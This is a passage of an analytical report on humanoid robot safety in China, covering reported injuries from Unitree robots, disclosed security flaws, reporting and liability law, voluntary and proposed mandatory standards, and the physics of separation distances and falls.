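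Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it with the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But a 10-kilogram object exerts roughly 100 newtons when it is simply resting on a surface. The force of an impact depends on how fast the foot is moving and how quickly it stops. If the moving part of a leg had an effective mass of 2 kilograms and was travelling at 3 metres per second, stopping it in a fiftieth of a second would take an average force of 300 newtons. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a single force figure is a poor guide to how badly a kick could hurt a child.

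Lim also reports that a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province in March and injured a child. G1s thus injured two children at the same kind of event in about three months. In both cases, a limb moved through space that a child had entered.

In a third case, a robot runner at a robot sports event left its track and collided with a spectator. Lim dates the event to May, but Beijing held its first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. The error is small, but it shows how unreliable a record made up of press reports can be.

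An earlier festival incident is better known but seems to have caused no injury. In February 2025, a widely shared video showed a Unitree H1 lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. According to press reports, this happened in Tianjin and the organisers blamed a robot failure. There is little public evidence beyond the video, which can't show whether the cause was a software fault, a stumble or an operator's mistake.

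The most recent case damaged only the robot. On 22 October 2026, a day after its unveiling, Unitree's H2-X failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) mentions no injury and says that Unitree did not respond to its questions. The model was not yet in mass production, and a failed stunt is weak evidence of how a robot would behave at walking pace. But the detached piece of leg could have hit someone in the audience, and Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue, where people would be close by.

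Unitree's shares rose 20 percent the next day, probably because of other news from the conference, including the founder's prediction of a breakthrough in physical AI. The rise still suggests that a public failure does a maker very little harm if nobody is injured.

Every robot identified in these accounts is a Unitree. The company shipped about a third of the world's humanoids in early 2026, and its cheap, athletic models are well suited to stunts, so this doesn't show that its robots are more dangerous than comparable ones. The known injuries mostly involve older problems, such as poor crowd control and robots performing routines without sensing their surroundings. None of the accounts attributes an injury to a vision-language-action model misreading a scene, so they provide almost no evidence of how safe these newer planners will be.

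### What a few videos can show

Hundreds of spectators film robot shows on their phones, but an injury in a private factory, such as a worker's bruised arm, may never become public. The absence of well-known factory injuries is therefore weak evidence that factories are safe. The press is also less likely to report minor injuries than dramatic ones.

An injury rate requires three numbers that nobody has published. If $k$ injuries become known in a year, $q$ is the share of all injuries that become known, $N$ is the number of robots and $h$ is the hours each one works, then

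$$\text{injuries per hour} = \frac{k}{q \times N \times h}.$$

If 2,000 show robots each performed for 200 hours in 2026, they would have performed for 400,000 hours in total. If the two injured children were the only known cases and every injury became public, the rate would be one injury per 200,000 hours. If only one injury in ten became public, it would be one per 20,000. Chance widens the range further, because two known cases in a year are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 known cases a year. Allowing for both underreporting and chance, the rate could be anywhere from one injury per 1.65 million hours to one per 5,500.

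A regulator couldn't base a decision on a range that wide. Better data would narrow it quickly, and some may already exist. If the November reports from the deployment programme included hours of operation and every injury or emergency stop, officials could calculate the first useful rates for factories and services.

### Security flaws

Someone who hacks into a robot can use its cameras and may be able to move its arms and legs. Researchers have published several flaws in Unitree's products that allow this kind of break-in.

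In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a remote-access service that came installed on Unitree's four-legged Go1 robot. Anyone with the service's key could reach connected robots over the internet, watch through their cameras and control them. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key, and it shut the service down.

In September 2025 the same two researchers published details of a flaw in the wireless set-up of four Unitree robots: two four-legged models and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot's computer and then use that robot to attack others within range. The researchers said they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. A few days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

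That month the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics also reported that the G1 sent information about its condition to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its user. Although this was not a break-in, it bears directly on foreign governments' worries about Chinese robots.

The September flaw is the most serious for physical safety. An attacker who controls the whole computer may be able to switch off speed or force limits that exist only in software. The attacker might also alter the robot's records, which would complicate any accident investigation. No published injury has been traced to hacking. Unitree's flaws have been found partly because its robots are cheap and popular with researchers. Robots from less studied makers may have similar flaws.

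### Who must report an accident

Chinese law imposes no general duty to report robot accidents as such, but several older rules apply, depending on where the accident happens and how serious it is.

After a workplace accident, the Work Safety Law and a State Council regulation from 2007 require people at the scene to immediately tell the head of the business, who must report it to the local authorities within an hour. The regulation's lowest grade of accident covers fewer than three deaths, fewer than ten serious injuries or direct losses below 10 million yuan. A crushed hand would probably qualify, but a bruise or a near miss would not. Engineers most need to hear about near misses, because these happen more often than injuries and can reveal the same fault.

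Recall rules for consumer products, in force since 2020, require a firm to tell the provincial market regulator within two working days if a possible defect has caused, or could cause, death or serious injury. These rules would cover a humanoid sold for the home but probably not a factory model, and it is less clear whether they cover a robot rented out for shows. The duty applies only if there is a possible defect, so a maker that believes its robot worked as intended and the organiser let the crowd too close may conclude that it has nothing to report.

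Regulations from 2021 require makers of network products to report a security vulnerability to MIIT within two days of learning about it. A robot maker may therefore have a clearer duty to tell the ministry about a security flaw than about an incident in which its robot kicks a child.

None of these channels produces a public count of robot injuries. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that in December 2026 MIIT proposed two measures that could help investigators reconstruct events, a data-recording standard and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot.

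### Who pays

An injured person can use several routes to compensation, and the best one depends on what went wrong.

If the robot was defective, the Civil Code lets the victim claim compensation from either the maker or the seller without proving that the maker was careless. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger or, where national or sector safety standards exist, a failure to meet them. Few such standards exist for humanoids so far, so a victim has to argue that the danger was unreasonable. A binding rule that a robot must stop when someone enters its reach would make the Xinjiang case much simpler.

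The Product Quality Law also gives makers a defence if science could not have revealed the defect when they put the product on the market. The maker of a robot that learns might argue that nobody could have foreseen how its model would react to a rare combination of light, clothing and movement. The victim could reply that engineers have known for years that such models fail in unfamiliar scenes, so the danger was foreseeable even if the particular mistake was not.

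If poor crowd control caused the injury, a claim would more naturally be made against the organiser or venue. The Civil Code makes operators of public places and organisers of mass events liable when they fail in their duty to keep people safe. An employer is generally liable for harm that its staff cause at work, which would include an employee who triggered a robot's kick at the wrong moment. A court could reduce the compensation if a child's guardians were also at fault.

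Responsibility for an accident is harder to settle when the robot is rented. The maker may blame the rental firm for poor maintenance, the rental firm may blame the venue's operator for not putting up a barrier, and the operator may say nobody told it how far the robot could reach. The rental contract can divide the cost between them, but the victim's family still has to work out whom to sue.

Injured workers have a simpler claim, because employers must pay into work-injury insurance, which covers treatment and compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. An employer that has not paid its contributions must cover the benefits itself.

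Insurance against injuring the public is less settled. Several Chinese insurers began offering robot policies in 2025 that cover both damage to the machine and injury to other people, but they have the same shortage of data as the regulators. For the show robot that works 200 hours a year, the range of injury rates above gives an expected cost of about 6 to 1,800 yuan a year, assuming an average injury costs 50,000 yuan.

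Even the upper figure is less than 2 percent of the price of a G1, so ordinary injuries shouldn't make cover unaffordable. But one death or permanent disability could cost many times the assumed average, and an insurer that can't estimate how often these will happen has to charge more or exclude them. Insurers could also require barriers, trained operators and a record of operating hours before covering a show, which would give organisers a financial reason to keep crowds back before any new standard takes effect.

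## Which Chinese safety rules bind, and from when

As of early December 2026, China has no mandatory standard in force specifically for humanoid robots. Companies that sell them must still obey general laws on products, data and online services, as well as some older robot standards when the robots are used in factories. The newer rules that name humanoids are either voluntary or unfinished.

| Rule | Legal force | Status |
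|---|---|---|
| Product Quality Law | Binding | In force |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Binding | In force since November 2021 |
| Measures on facial recognition | Binding | In force since June 2025 |
| Rules on human-like AI services | Binding on service providers | Rolled out on 15 July 2026 |
| Industrial robot safety, GB 11291 parts 1 and 2 | Issued as mandatory, for industrial settings | Published in 2011 and 2013 |
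| Personal care robot safety, GB/T 36530 | Recommended | Published in 2018 |
| Lifecycle management of humanoids | Voluntary | Published in May 2026 |
| Six national standards for humanoids | Recommended | Effective from 1 April 2027 |
| Standards system for the humanoid industry | A plan, with no duties for makers | Draft; comments closed on 23 September 2026 |
| Ethics guidelines for robot research and development | Guidance | Issued on 30 November 2026 |
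| Nine mandatory standards for humanoids | Binding once in force | Proposed on 2 December 2026 |

### What a robot on sale today must meet

The Product Quality Law requires products to be free of unreasonable danger, even if no standard exists for them. But its main safety penalty applies only to goods that fail a national or sector safety standard. The firm must stop making and selling the goods, forfeits them, and pays a fine of one to three times their value. For ten factory humanoids at 300,000 yuan each, the fine would be 3 to 9 million yuan. To impose it, an inspector has to name the standard that the robot failed, and few such standards cover humanoids.

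GB 11291 follows the international safety standard for industrial robots and covers reprogrammable machines with several joints, fixed or mobile. It could therefore apply to a humanoid on a production line, but not to one in a shop, in a home or on a stage. Even in a factory the fit is awkward, because the drafters had robot arms in mind, and a humanoid, unlike an arm on a pedestal, can fall over when it loses power.

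GB/T 36530, the standard for personal care robots, fits a home humanoid better but is only recommended. The China Robot certification mark, which government bodies launched in 2016, is also voluntary. The compulsory mark, CCC, applies to a list of product types. Robot vacuum cleaners need it because they are household appliances, and many power adapters need it too, but humanoids don't appear to have their own category.

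Data law is stricter. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs a legal basis such as consent to handle personal data, separate consent for sensitive data such as faces, and a parent's consent for the data of children under 14. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover. Since June 2025, companies that use facial recognition have generally had to keep face data on the device unless the person separately consents to its transfer.

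These rules were not written for robots that film as they move around a home. If an owner consents to all data collection on the first day and a neighbour later visits with her son, the robot will film two people who haven't consented. The law exempts people who handle data for their own household affairs, which probably covers the owner but not a maker that receives the footage. The robot would need a way to detect the visitors and ask for their consent, or else it would have to avoid sending the footage to the maker. The facial recognition measures also exempt research and algorithm training, which leaves a gap because the industry wants robots to learn from what they see.

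### Rules for machines that act like companions

A second group of binding rules covers conversation. Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms offering AI companions must now detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users full control of their personal data.

It is less clear how far these rules apply to robots. The December 2025 draft covered AI products and services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound, video or similar means. A robot that has emotional conversations with its user fits that description well. It is harder to say whether touch, such as a hug, counts as a "similar means", which matters because touch is what distinguishes a companion robot from a companion app.

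Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the draft also placed special duties on "emotional companionship services" without defining them. Providers could not obstruct users who wanted to stop. They also had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, as far as privacy allowed, and intervene in extreme cases. To make these assessments, a robot's maker would have to collect some of the most intimate data in the house.

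Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, adds that providers would need internal systems for ethics review and emergency planning, and would have to warn users about the risk of dependence. The proposal also barred services that harm users' physical health. Read broadly, that could include a robot that knocks someone over, but the surrounding duties all concern what a system says and how users come to feel about it. A regulator would find product law easier to apply to that kind of accident.

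### Local rules

Cities and provinces can pass ordinances that bind within their borders, and the Administrative Penalties Law lets those ordinances impose fines. So far they have mostly used ordinances to promote the industry. Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, has had an ordinance on embodied-AI robots since May 2025, titled as a regulation for "promoting" the industry.

Shanghai's AI ordinance, in force since October 2022, has more potential as a safety rule. It provides for a list of high-risk AI products and services that must pass a compliance review, while less risky ones need only disclosure beforehand and controls afterwards. The ordinance doesn't itself put humanoids on the list, but if the city added them, it would have something close to approval before sale without waiting for the central government.

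A better-known Shanghai document has no legal force. Five local industry bodies, including a law society and a humanoid robot centre, published it as a set of guidelines at the city's annual AI conference in July 2024. Under these guidelines, makers should prepare for emergencies, train users in lawful use and ensure that their robots don't threaten human security (OODA Loop, 2024).

Local technical standards don't bind either, and nor do the standards that MIIT approves for its own sectors, however firmly their authors phrase them.

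In May 2026, MIIT's standardization committee published a lifecycle-management standard under which every humanoid must have a unique, unchangeable identity number. Makers had already obtained numbers for 28,000 robots, according to 陈 in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!*, an article for the news site 环球网. The standard must be voluntary, because only national standards can be mandatory and 央视网 describes those of October 2026 as the first national standards for humanoids. The high take-up shows that makers will follow a voluntary rule when it is cheap and the ministry's own committee asks for it. They may be less willing to follow one that requires more expensive changes, such as adding a second brake.

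### Six standards about ability

The market regulator, SAMR, approved the first six national standards for humanoid robots in Announcement No. 43 of 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for general rules, perception, planning, motion control and object handling. The sixth describes a simulation platform for running the same tests on different makers' robots. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the perception standard, GB/T 48317.2, as recommended. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), a trade-site article, describes all six as recommended.

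The most detailed account is 卓然 (2026), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, a Beijing Daily interview with 鄂磊, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting on motion control. These are the published figures:

| Subject | Figure |
|---|---|
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second |
| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
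| Joint control cycle | At most 1 millisecond |
| Top stable walking speed, flat ground, no load | At least 1 metre per second |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90 percent success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85 percent success |
| Heavy work | Moves 15 kilograms or more |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95 percent accuracy |
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 metres per second, "suggested" |

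Only the last row is clearly a safety figure. The timing figures also help with safety, since a robot walking at half a metre per second moves only a centimetre between computations if it computes its movements every 20 milliseconds. But 鄂磊 explains them in terms of performance, saying that below 200 updates a second a humanoid can barely move and can't do its job. He describes the numbers as minimums.

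The standards' minimum requirements are low for some uses. 卓然 illustrates them with a humanoid that picks up a cup of water and takes it to someone sitting two metres away. If the robot reads the scene correctly 95 percent of the time, grasps the cup 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of failure are independent, it completes both steps in $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5$ percent of attempts. About one attempt in seven fails before the robot starts to hand over the cup. That may be acceptable for water, but for hot tea it depends on how the robot fails, and the published success rates don't distinguish between leaving the cup on the table and spilling it into someone's lap.

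None of this makes the six standards useless for safety, because one shared test may expose a bad machine sooner than ten incompatible ones.

### What "suggested" means

卓然 calls 0.5 metres per second both the suggested top speed near people and a safety "red line" written into a national standard. "Suggested" is closer to its legal status, since the figure seems to be optional in two separate ways.

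The standard is recommended, so a maker may ignore all of it. Chinese standards also distinguish between requirements, marked by 应 ("shall"), and advice, marked by 宜 ("should"). The Beijing Daily article uses 应 for the 20-millisecond limit and 宜 for the 1-millisecond one. The speed limit is described as "suggested" (建议), which sounds like advice. If the clause on speed uses 宜, a robot that walks past people at 0.8 metres per second could still comply with the standard.

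The speed limit could still become legally binding. A hospital could write it into a tender, and the supplier would then have to meet it under the contract. A state company could include it in the test that robots must pass under the June 2026 deployment programme. A maker that advertised the limit as a feature of its robot could be liable if the robot exceeded it.

A court might also use the standard, because the Product Quality Law doesn't limit defects to breaches of mandatory standards. An injured person could argue that 0.5 metres per second is now the accepted safe speed. The maker would answer that the standard is voluntary and mostly about performance, and that whoever set the robot's speed that day was responsible. The injured person's argument is reasonable, but it would be much stronger if the figure appeared in a mandatory standard with the word 应 ("shall").

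The proposed mandatory standard on mechanical safety would be a natural place for the walking-speed limit, though nothing published so far commits the drafters to including it. The limit also doesn't cover other movements, such as a kick from a robot that is standing still.

### A plan for a hundred more

MIIT's draft guideline of August 2026 sets out what standard-writers should work on and proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 firms promoting and applying them. The Xinhua report *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026) lists the guideline's six areas: common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, whole robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes essentially the same six "pillars" in a framework that MIIT's standardization committee unveiled on 28 February. The ministry therefore seems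 to have adopted its committee's plan with few changes to the outline.

Safety and ethics form one of the six areas. The other five will also include some safety requirements, such as those for joint strength and battery reliability. The draft also calls for grading robots by capability, common identity codes, and assessments of humanoids' effects on society. For industry, it aims at "structured and semi-structured" environments, according to Xinhua. These are places at least partly arranged to suit the machine. This focus is sensible because rules are much easier to write for a tidy factory than for a kitchen.

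Most of the hundred standards will probably be voluntary. If the nine mandatory standards proposed in December count towards the total and no other mandatory ones follow, more than 90 will not be binding on their own.

Several standards proposed in June 2026 are meant to bring humanoid robots into wider use. 周 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*, reports that wheeled inspection robots can't reach about 30 percent of the inspection points in electrical substations. Humanoids might reach them, but the lack of a standard was holding back their use. The proposed substation standard would set technical requirements in eight areas and cover management of the robots from start to finish. Its stated aims include overcoming buyers' fear of using humanoids. Another proposal would measure how well humanoids work in appliance factories, and a third covers after-sales service. Although the substation standard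 would be voluntary, a grid company could make every supplier follow it by requiring it in tenders, but a family buying a robot has no such bargaining power.

### The science ministry's guidelines

The Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics guidelines of 30 November 2026 apply to research and development. According to Xinhua's summary, they set out a principle of "human primacy". Developers should make it possible for a person to intervene, take control, and suspend, adjust or end what the robot is doing. Robots should not hide that they are machines, or imitate human identity in ways that could lead to mistakes. Developers of robots for children, old people and disabled people should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

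These guidelines call for robots to have a built-in way for the user or supervisor to stop them, but they don't give officials the power to take a model off the market. They also leave each developer to decide who takes over from the robot. In a factory, it can be a trained worker a few metres away. In the home of a frail man who lives alone, it may have to be an operator at the maker's offices, who would need to see through the robot's cameras. For the operator to step in faster, the maker would need more access to the home.

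Guidelines of this kind carry no fines, but they may gain some force through ethics review. Since December 2023, national rules have required companies and institutes to submit certain research to an ethics committee. A few kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks, also need a second review by outside experts. A care humanoid could plausibly qualify. A committee that used the new guidelines as its checklist could reject a robot that gave humans no way to take control. But the committee would be reviewing a research project, and the guidelines don't require anyone to inspect the robots that come off the production line.

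### Nine mandatory standards, at the first step

MIIT's proposal of 2 December 2026 is the first attempt to write binding rules for humanoids as a class. According to Stan, it covers electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, whole-machine management, and ethics.

The first four are familiar from other electrical goods. Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither interferes with other equipment nor malfunctions because of interference from it. Such malfunctions are more serious in a device with legs. Cryptography and personal data are relevant to the break-ins and data transfers that researchers found in Unitree's robots. A data recorder would help investigators tell a software fault from an operator's mistake. "Whole-machine management" may make the voluntary identity codes compulsory,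 but this isn't clear from the title alone.

The ethics standard, which has received the most publicity, covers humanoids that work close to people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. 周 and 张 report that its planned contents range from algorithms to social fairness and would give duties to everyone from the developer to the recycler. Mandatory standards must be verifiable, but a laboratory could verify some of these provisions much more easily than others.

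| Planned provision | How a laboratory could check it | What the drafters still have to define |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot while switched on | Switch it on and observe | How often, and in what form for a deaf or blind user |
| One-touch control to turn off the emotional mode | Press it and observe | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
| The user actively confirms intimate physical contact | Try the contact without confirming | What is intimate, and who confirms for someone with dementia |
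| Automatic protection in private settings | Test in a mock bathroom or bedroom | Which settings are private, and how the robot recognises them |
| Encrypted biometric data, timed deletion, permanent erasure at scrapping | Inspect the storage | Whether the duty extends to copies on servers and to models trained on the data |
| A unique identifier that nobody can alter | Try to alter it | How much effort the identifier has to withstand |
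| No inducing of emotional dependence, and limits on excessive companionship | No obvious test | What dependence is, how much companionship is too much, and how to tell inducement from good company |

The effect of the rule on consent to contact depends heavily on its wording. The rule makes obvious sense for a companion robot that offers a hug, but a care robot that lifts a patient out of bed and washes her also touches her intimately, perhaps several times a day. If she has to confirm each touch, the robot becomes tiresome and perhaps unsafe, because stopping halfway through a lift to wait for confirmation is worse than not lifting her at all. If one confirmation covers the whole morning, she needs a way to withdraw it while the robot is holding her.

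The last row conflicts most with products already on sale. On 30 June 2026, UBTech unveiled the U1, a lifelike full-size humanoid for homes with an "emotional" language model that, the company says, recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 percent accuracy. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports the company's position that the robots offer "emotional companionship", which national policy encourages, and are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. Five months later, the ministry proposed to limit *excessive* emotional companionship. The two positions can be consistent only if someone defines "excessive". UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the firms helping to draft the standard.

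Two industry associations had already issued a voluntary initiative on companion humanoids on 4 July, urging firms to practise "technology for good". The proposed standard is the first sign that the government thinks voluntary appeals won't be enough.

For now, as 工业和信息化部's notice makes clear, the nine standards are only project applications, and even their titles may change before SAMR approves anything.

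### When the nine could take effect

AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary, gives all nine standards an 18-month drafting cycle. This is weak evidence, and the main text of MIIT's notice doesn't confirm it, but the figure is plausible. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced in April 2025 that drafting of the technical requirements could begin, and SAMR published the finished standards in October 2026, about 18 months later. Those standards were voluntary, whereas mandatory ones usually need more consultation and have an ordinary limit of two years.

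Approval normally adds two months, and then the transition period begins. The six voluntary standards have a transition period of nearly six months. Two recent mandatory standards from other industries had longer ones, about eight months for electric bicycles and about fifteen for electric-car batteries.

The calculation below adds up the humanoids sold between 1 January 2027 and the day the standards take effect, assuming that SAMR issues the project plans at the end of January 2027. The low starting point is Counterpoint's 2026 forecast of about 50,000 shipments worldwide, mostly by Chinese makers, and the high one is MIIT's forecast of 100,000 made in China. The last column starts from 50,000 and assumes that sales double every year, which is slower than the growth from 2025 to 2026.

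| Drafting | Transition | In force | Sold at 50,000 a year | Sold at 100,000 a year | Sold if sales double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, as reported | 6 months | April 2029 | 112,500 | 225,000 | 400,000 |
| 24 months, the ordinary limit | 12 months | April 2030 | 162,500 | 325,000 | 900,000 |
| 36 months, with the full extension | 12 months | April 2031 | 212,500 | 425,000 | 1,900,000 |

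The fastest row is optimistic because it depends on the reported schedule holding and makers accepting a short transition. If the 18 months included approval, the date would be earlier, at about February 2029. MIIT could also finish the easier standards first, such as those for chargers, which have plenty of precedents, while standards on emotional dependence have almost none.

Under the last column, each year of delay roughly doubles the number of robots that predate the rules, though some will go abroad and some will wear out. UBTech's companion robots will be among them. The company had more than 13,361 pre-orders by July 2026. Deliveries are due to begin in September, more than two years before the ethics standard can plausibly bind anyone.

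A new mandatory standard generally doesn't make existing products illegal to use, so a family could keep an older robot, and a rental firm could perhaps keep renting one out. A software update might add the identity reminders and the emotional-mode switch to older models, but it can't add a force sensor or a softer shell. Getting those into the robots of 2027 and 2028 will depend on recommended standards, buyers' demands or the threat of a lawsuit.

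### What none of the rules covers

None of the nine listed subjects is the AI model that decides how the robot moves. This is odd, because 于秀明, deputy head of a state electronics standards institute, told 陈 that the safety risks of humanoids include loss of control during autonomous operation, along with overheating batteries and limbs that hit people. The battery and limb risks correspond to proposed standards on electrical and mechanical safety, but loss of control has no standard of its own. The drafters might cover part of it under mechanical safety or whole-machine management, but testing a robot's joints won't show how the model reacts to a child nearby.

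China examines some AI models before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The assessment largely covers a model's output, such as banned political content or discriminatory text. A companion robot's chat model may need this assessment, but the vision-language-action model that moves its arms does not.

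The six recommended standards come closer to addressing the problem because they include planning tests and a shared simulator. But they are voluntary and mostly measure whether a robot succeeds. No published provision requires a maker to repeat its tests after an update, even though a robot that passed in January may be running a different model by March.

No national rule requires approval of humanoids as a class before sale. MIIT announced in July that Chinese firms had developed more than 400 models, and a firm can sell a new one without having it inspected first. The Beijing platform for managing robots through their life cycle includes a "market approval" stage, according to *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, but the platform doesn't create a legal duty to get approval. Medical devices are an exception. A robot that its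 maker sells for treatment or rehabilitation may need registration with the drug and device regulator, but one sold as a "companion" for the same patient would not.

China already requires prior approval for some other products. Carmakers need MIIT's permission for each model, and since 2024 medium and large civilian drones have needed proof of airworthiness. Requiring it for robots would cause delays, and it isn't obvious what an inspector would be approving if a robot's software changes monthly. A middle course would require makers to submit test results and report major updates, but not to wait for permission.

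The rules also barely cover the people who run robots in public. A barrier would have done more than better cryptography to protect the two children hurt in 2026. Mass events require a police permit from 1,000 expected participants, but the regulation exempts parks and entertainment venues that put on shows as part of their normal business. A robot that kicks and spins at an amusement park may therefore need no permit. The ethics standard is meant to give operators duties, but the published summaries mention neither a minimum distance from the audience nor training for the person with the remote control.

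All nine proposed standards are for humanoids. A four-legged robot with an arm, or an arm on a wheeled base with no head, can hit a person just as hard but may fall outside them. If the mandatory standards adopted the August draft's definition, which requires a humanoid to work on its own, the maker of a remotely operated machine could argue that it wasn't a humanoid either. The drafters could close much of this gap by defining the products by features that affect how much harm they can do to a person nearby, such as weight, speed and reach, instead of by whether they look human.

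## Whether a walking, learning robot can be certified as safe

An independent body certifies a robot by checking it against a published standard and vouching for the result. This is routine for an arm bolted to a factory floor. A humanoid run by a neural network is harder to certify because it can fall on someone after it has stopped, and because nobody can tell from its software exactly what it will do. Engineers can certify some of its parts and assess it for one job behind barriers, but there is no accepted way yet to certify one for general use.

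### Fences, stops and limits

The oldest protection is a fence. The robot stops when someone opens the gate, so nobody is within reach while it moves, and safety hardly depends on how good its program is. Where workers pass parts in and out, a light curtain (a row of beams across the opening) serves the same purpose. An emergency stop typically cuts power to the motors while brakes lock the joints.

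Fences take up space and keep people from working alongside the robot, so some factories use sensors instead. In "speed and separation monitoring", the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner watches a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, $d_0$ the edge of the protective field and $d_1$ the edge of the warning field, the controller multiplies the robot's normal speed by

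$$s(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le d_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0} & d_0<d<d_1\\[2pt] 1 & d\ge d_1.\end{cases}$$

A person halfway across the warning field therefore halves the robot's speed.

"Power and force limiting" allows contact but keeps it gentle. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains it as a cap on the kinetic energy that the robot passes to the person, which engineers convert into a top speed:

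$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}.$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the largest force allowed on a part of the body, $k$ is that part's stiffness, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 allowed 280 newtons, with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. These values give an energy limit of about 1.6 joules. To stay within it, a 35-kilogram robot that walked into someone's chest as a rigid body could move at no more than 0.41 metres per second, slightly below the 0.5 that China's new voluntary standard suggests near people. Padding or a yielding arm would allow a higher speed.

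### How far away a person has to be

The current rule on distance is in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formulas moved there from ISO/TS 15066, into an annex that anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, write the minimum distance as

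$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a body part that enters the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. If the person walks at speed $v_h$, and the robot moves at $v_r$, reacts in time $T_r$ and brakes steadily at $a$, the formula becomes

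$$S_p=v_h\left(T_r+\frac{v_r}{a}\right)+v_rT_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2a}+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example in which a robot moves at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the three allowances total 0.33 metres. The table adds the same calculation for a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second.

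| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach until the robot stops | 0.72 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.06 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | 0.33 m | 0.33 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **1.21 m** | **1.90 m** |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance it must keep from a person by only 36 percent, because most of that distance allows for the person's own walking. At either speed, the robot must stay too far away to hand anyone a cup of water. It has to switch to force limiting for the last metre, so a care robot needs both distance keeping and force limiting, and a reliable way to change between them.

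The accuracy of the result also depends on its inputs. If a wet floor halved the braking, the distances would rise to 1.68 and 2.95 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors also change the inputs during use. In its example, a person measured at 2 metres is 0.86 metres too close under that day's conditions, though the original calculation would have classed that distance as safe.

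### A stopped robot can still fall

All these methods rely on a stopped robot being safe. That is reasonable for an arm on a pedestal, because its brakes hold it in place without power, but an emergency stop can make a slow balancing robot fall.

A 35-kilogram humanoid, about the weight of Unitree's G1, has little energy when it walks at 0.5 metres per second:

$$E_{\text{walk}}=\tfrac12 mv^2=\tfrac12\times35\times0.5^2\approx4\ \text{joules}.$$

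If its centre of mass is 0.65 metres above the floor (an assumed height), a fall releases about fifty times as much:

$$E_{\text{fall}}=mgh=35\times9.81\times0.65\approx220\ \text{joules}.$$

The second formula doesn't include walking speed, so it gives the same energy for a robot that falls while standing still, and a speed limit wouldn't reduce it. A person hit by the falling robot would absorb less than the full 220 joules, because some of the energy would go into the floor or the robot's joints and the robot's centre of mass would stop short of the ground. But even one percent of that energy, 2.2 joules, is more than the 1.6 joules allowed for the chest.

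The robot's upper body would also hit hardest. If it toppled like a stiff rod 1.3 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. Starting from a five-degree lean, the fall would take about a second. If its knees went limp, it would collapse differently, perhaps more gently, but nobody could rely on that.

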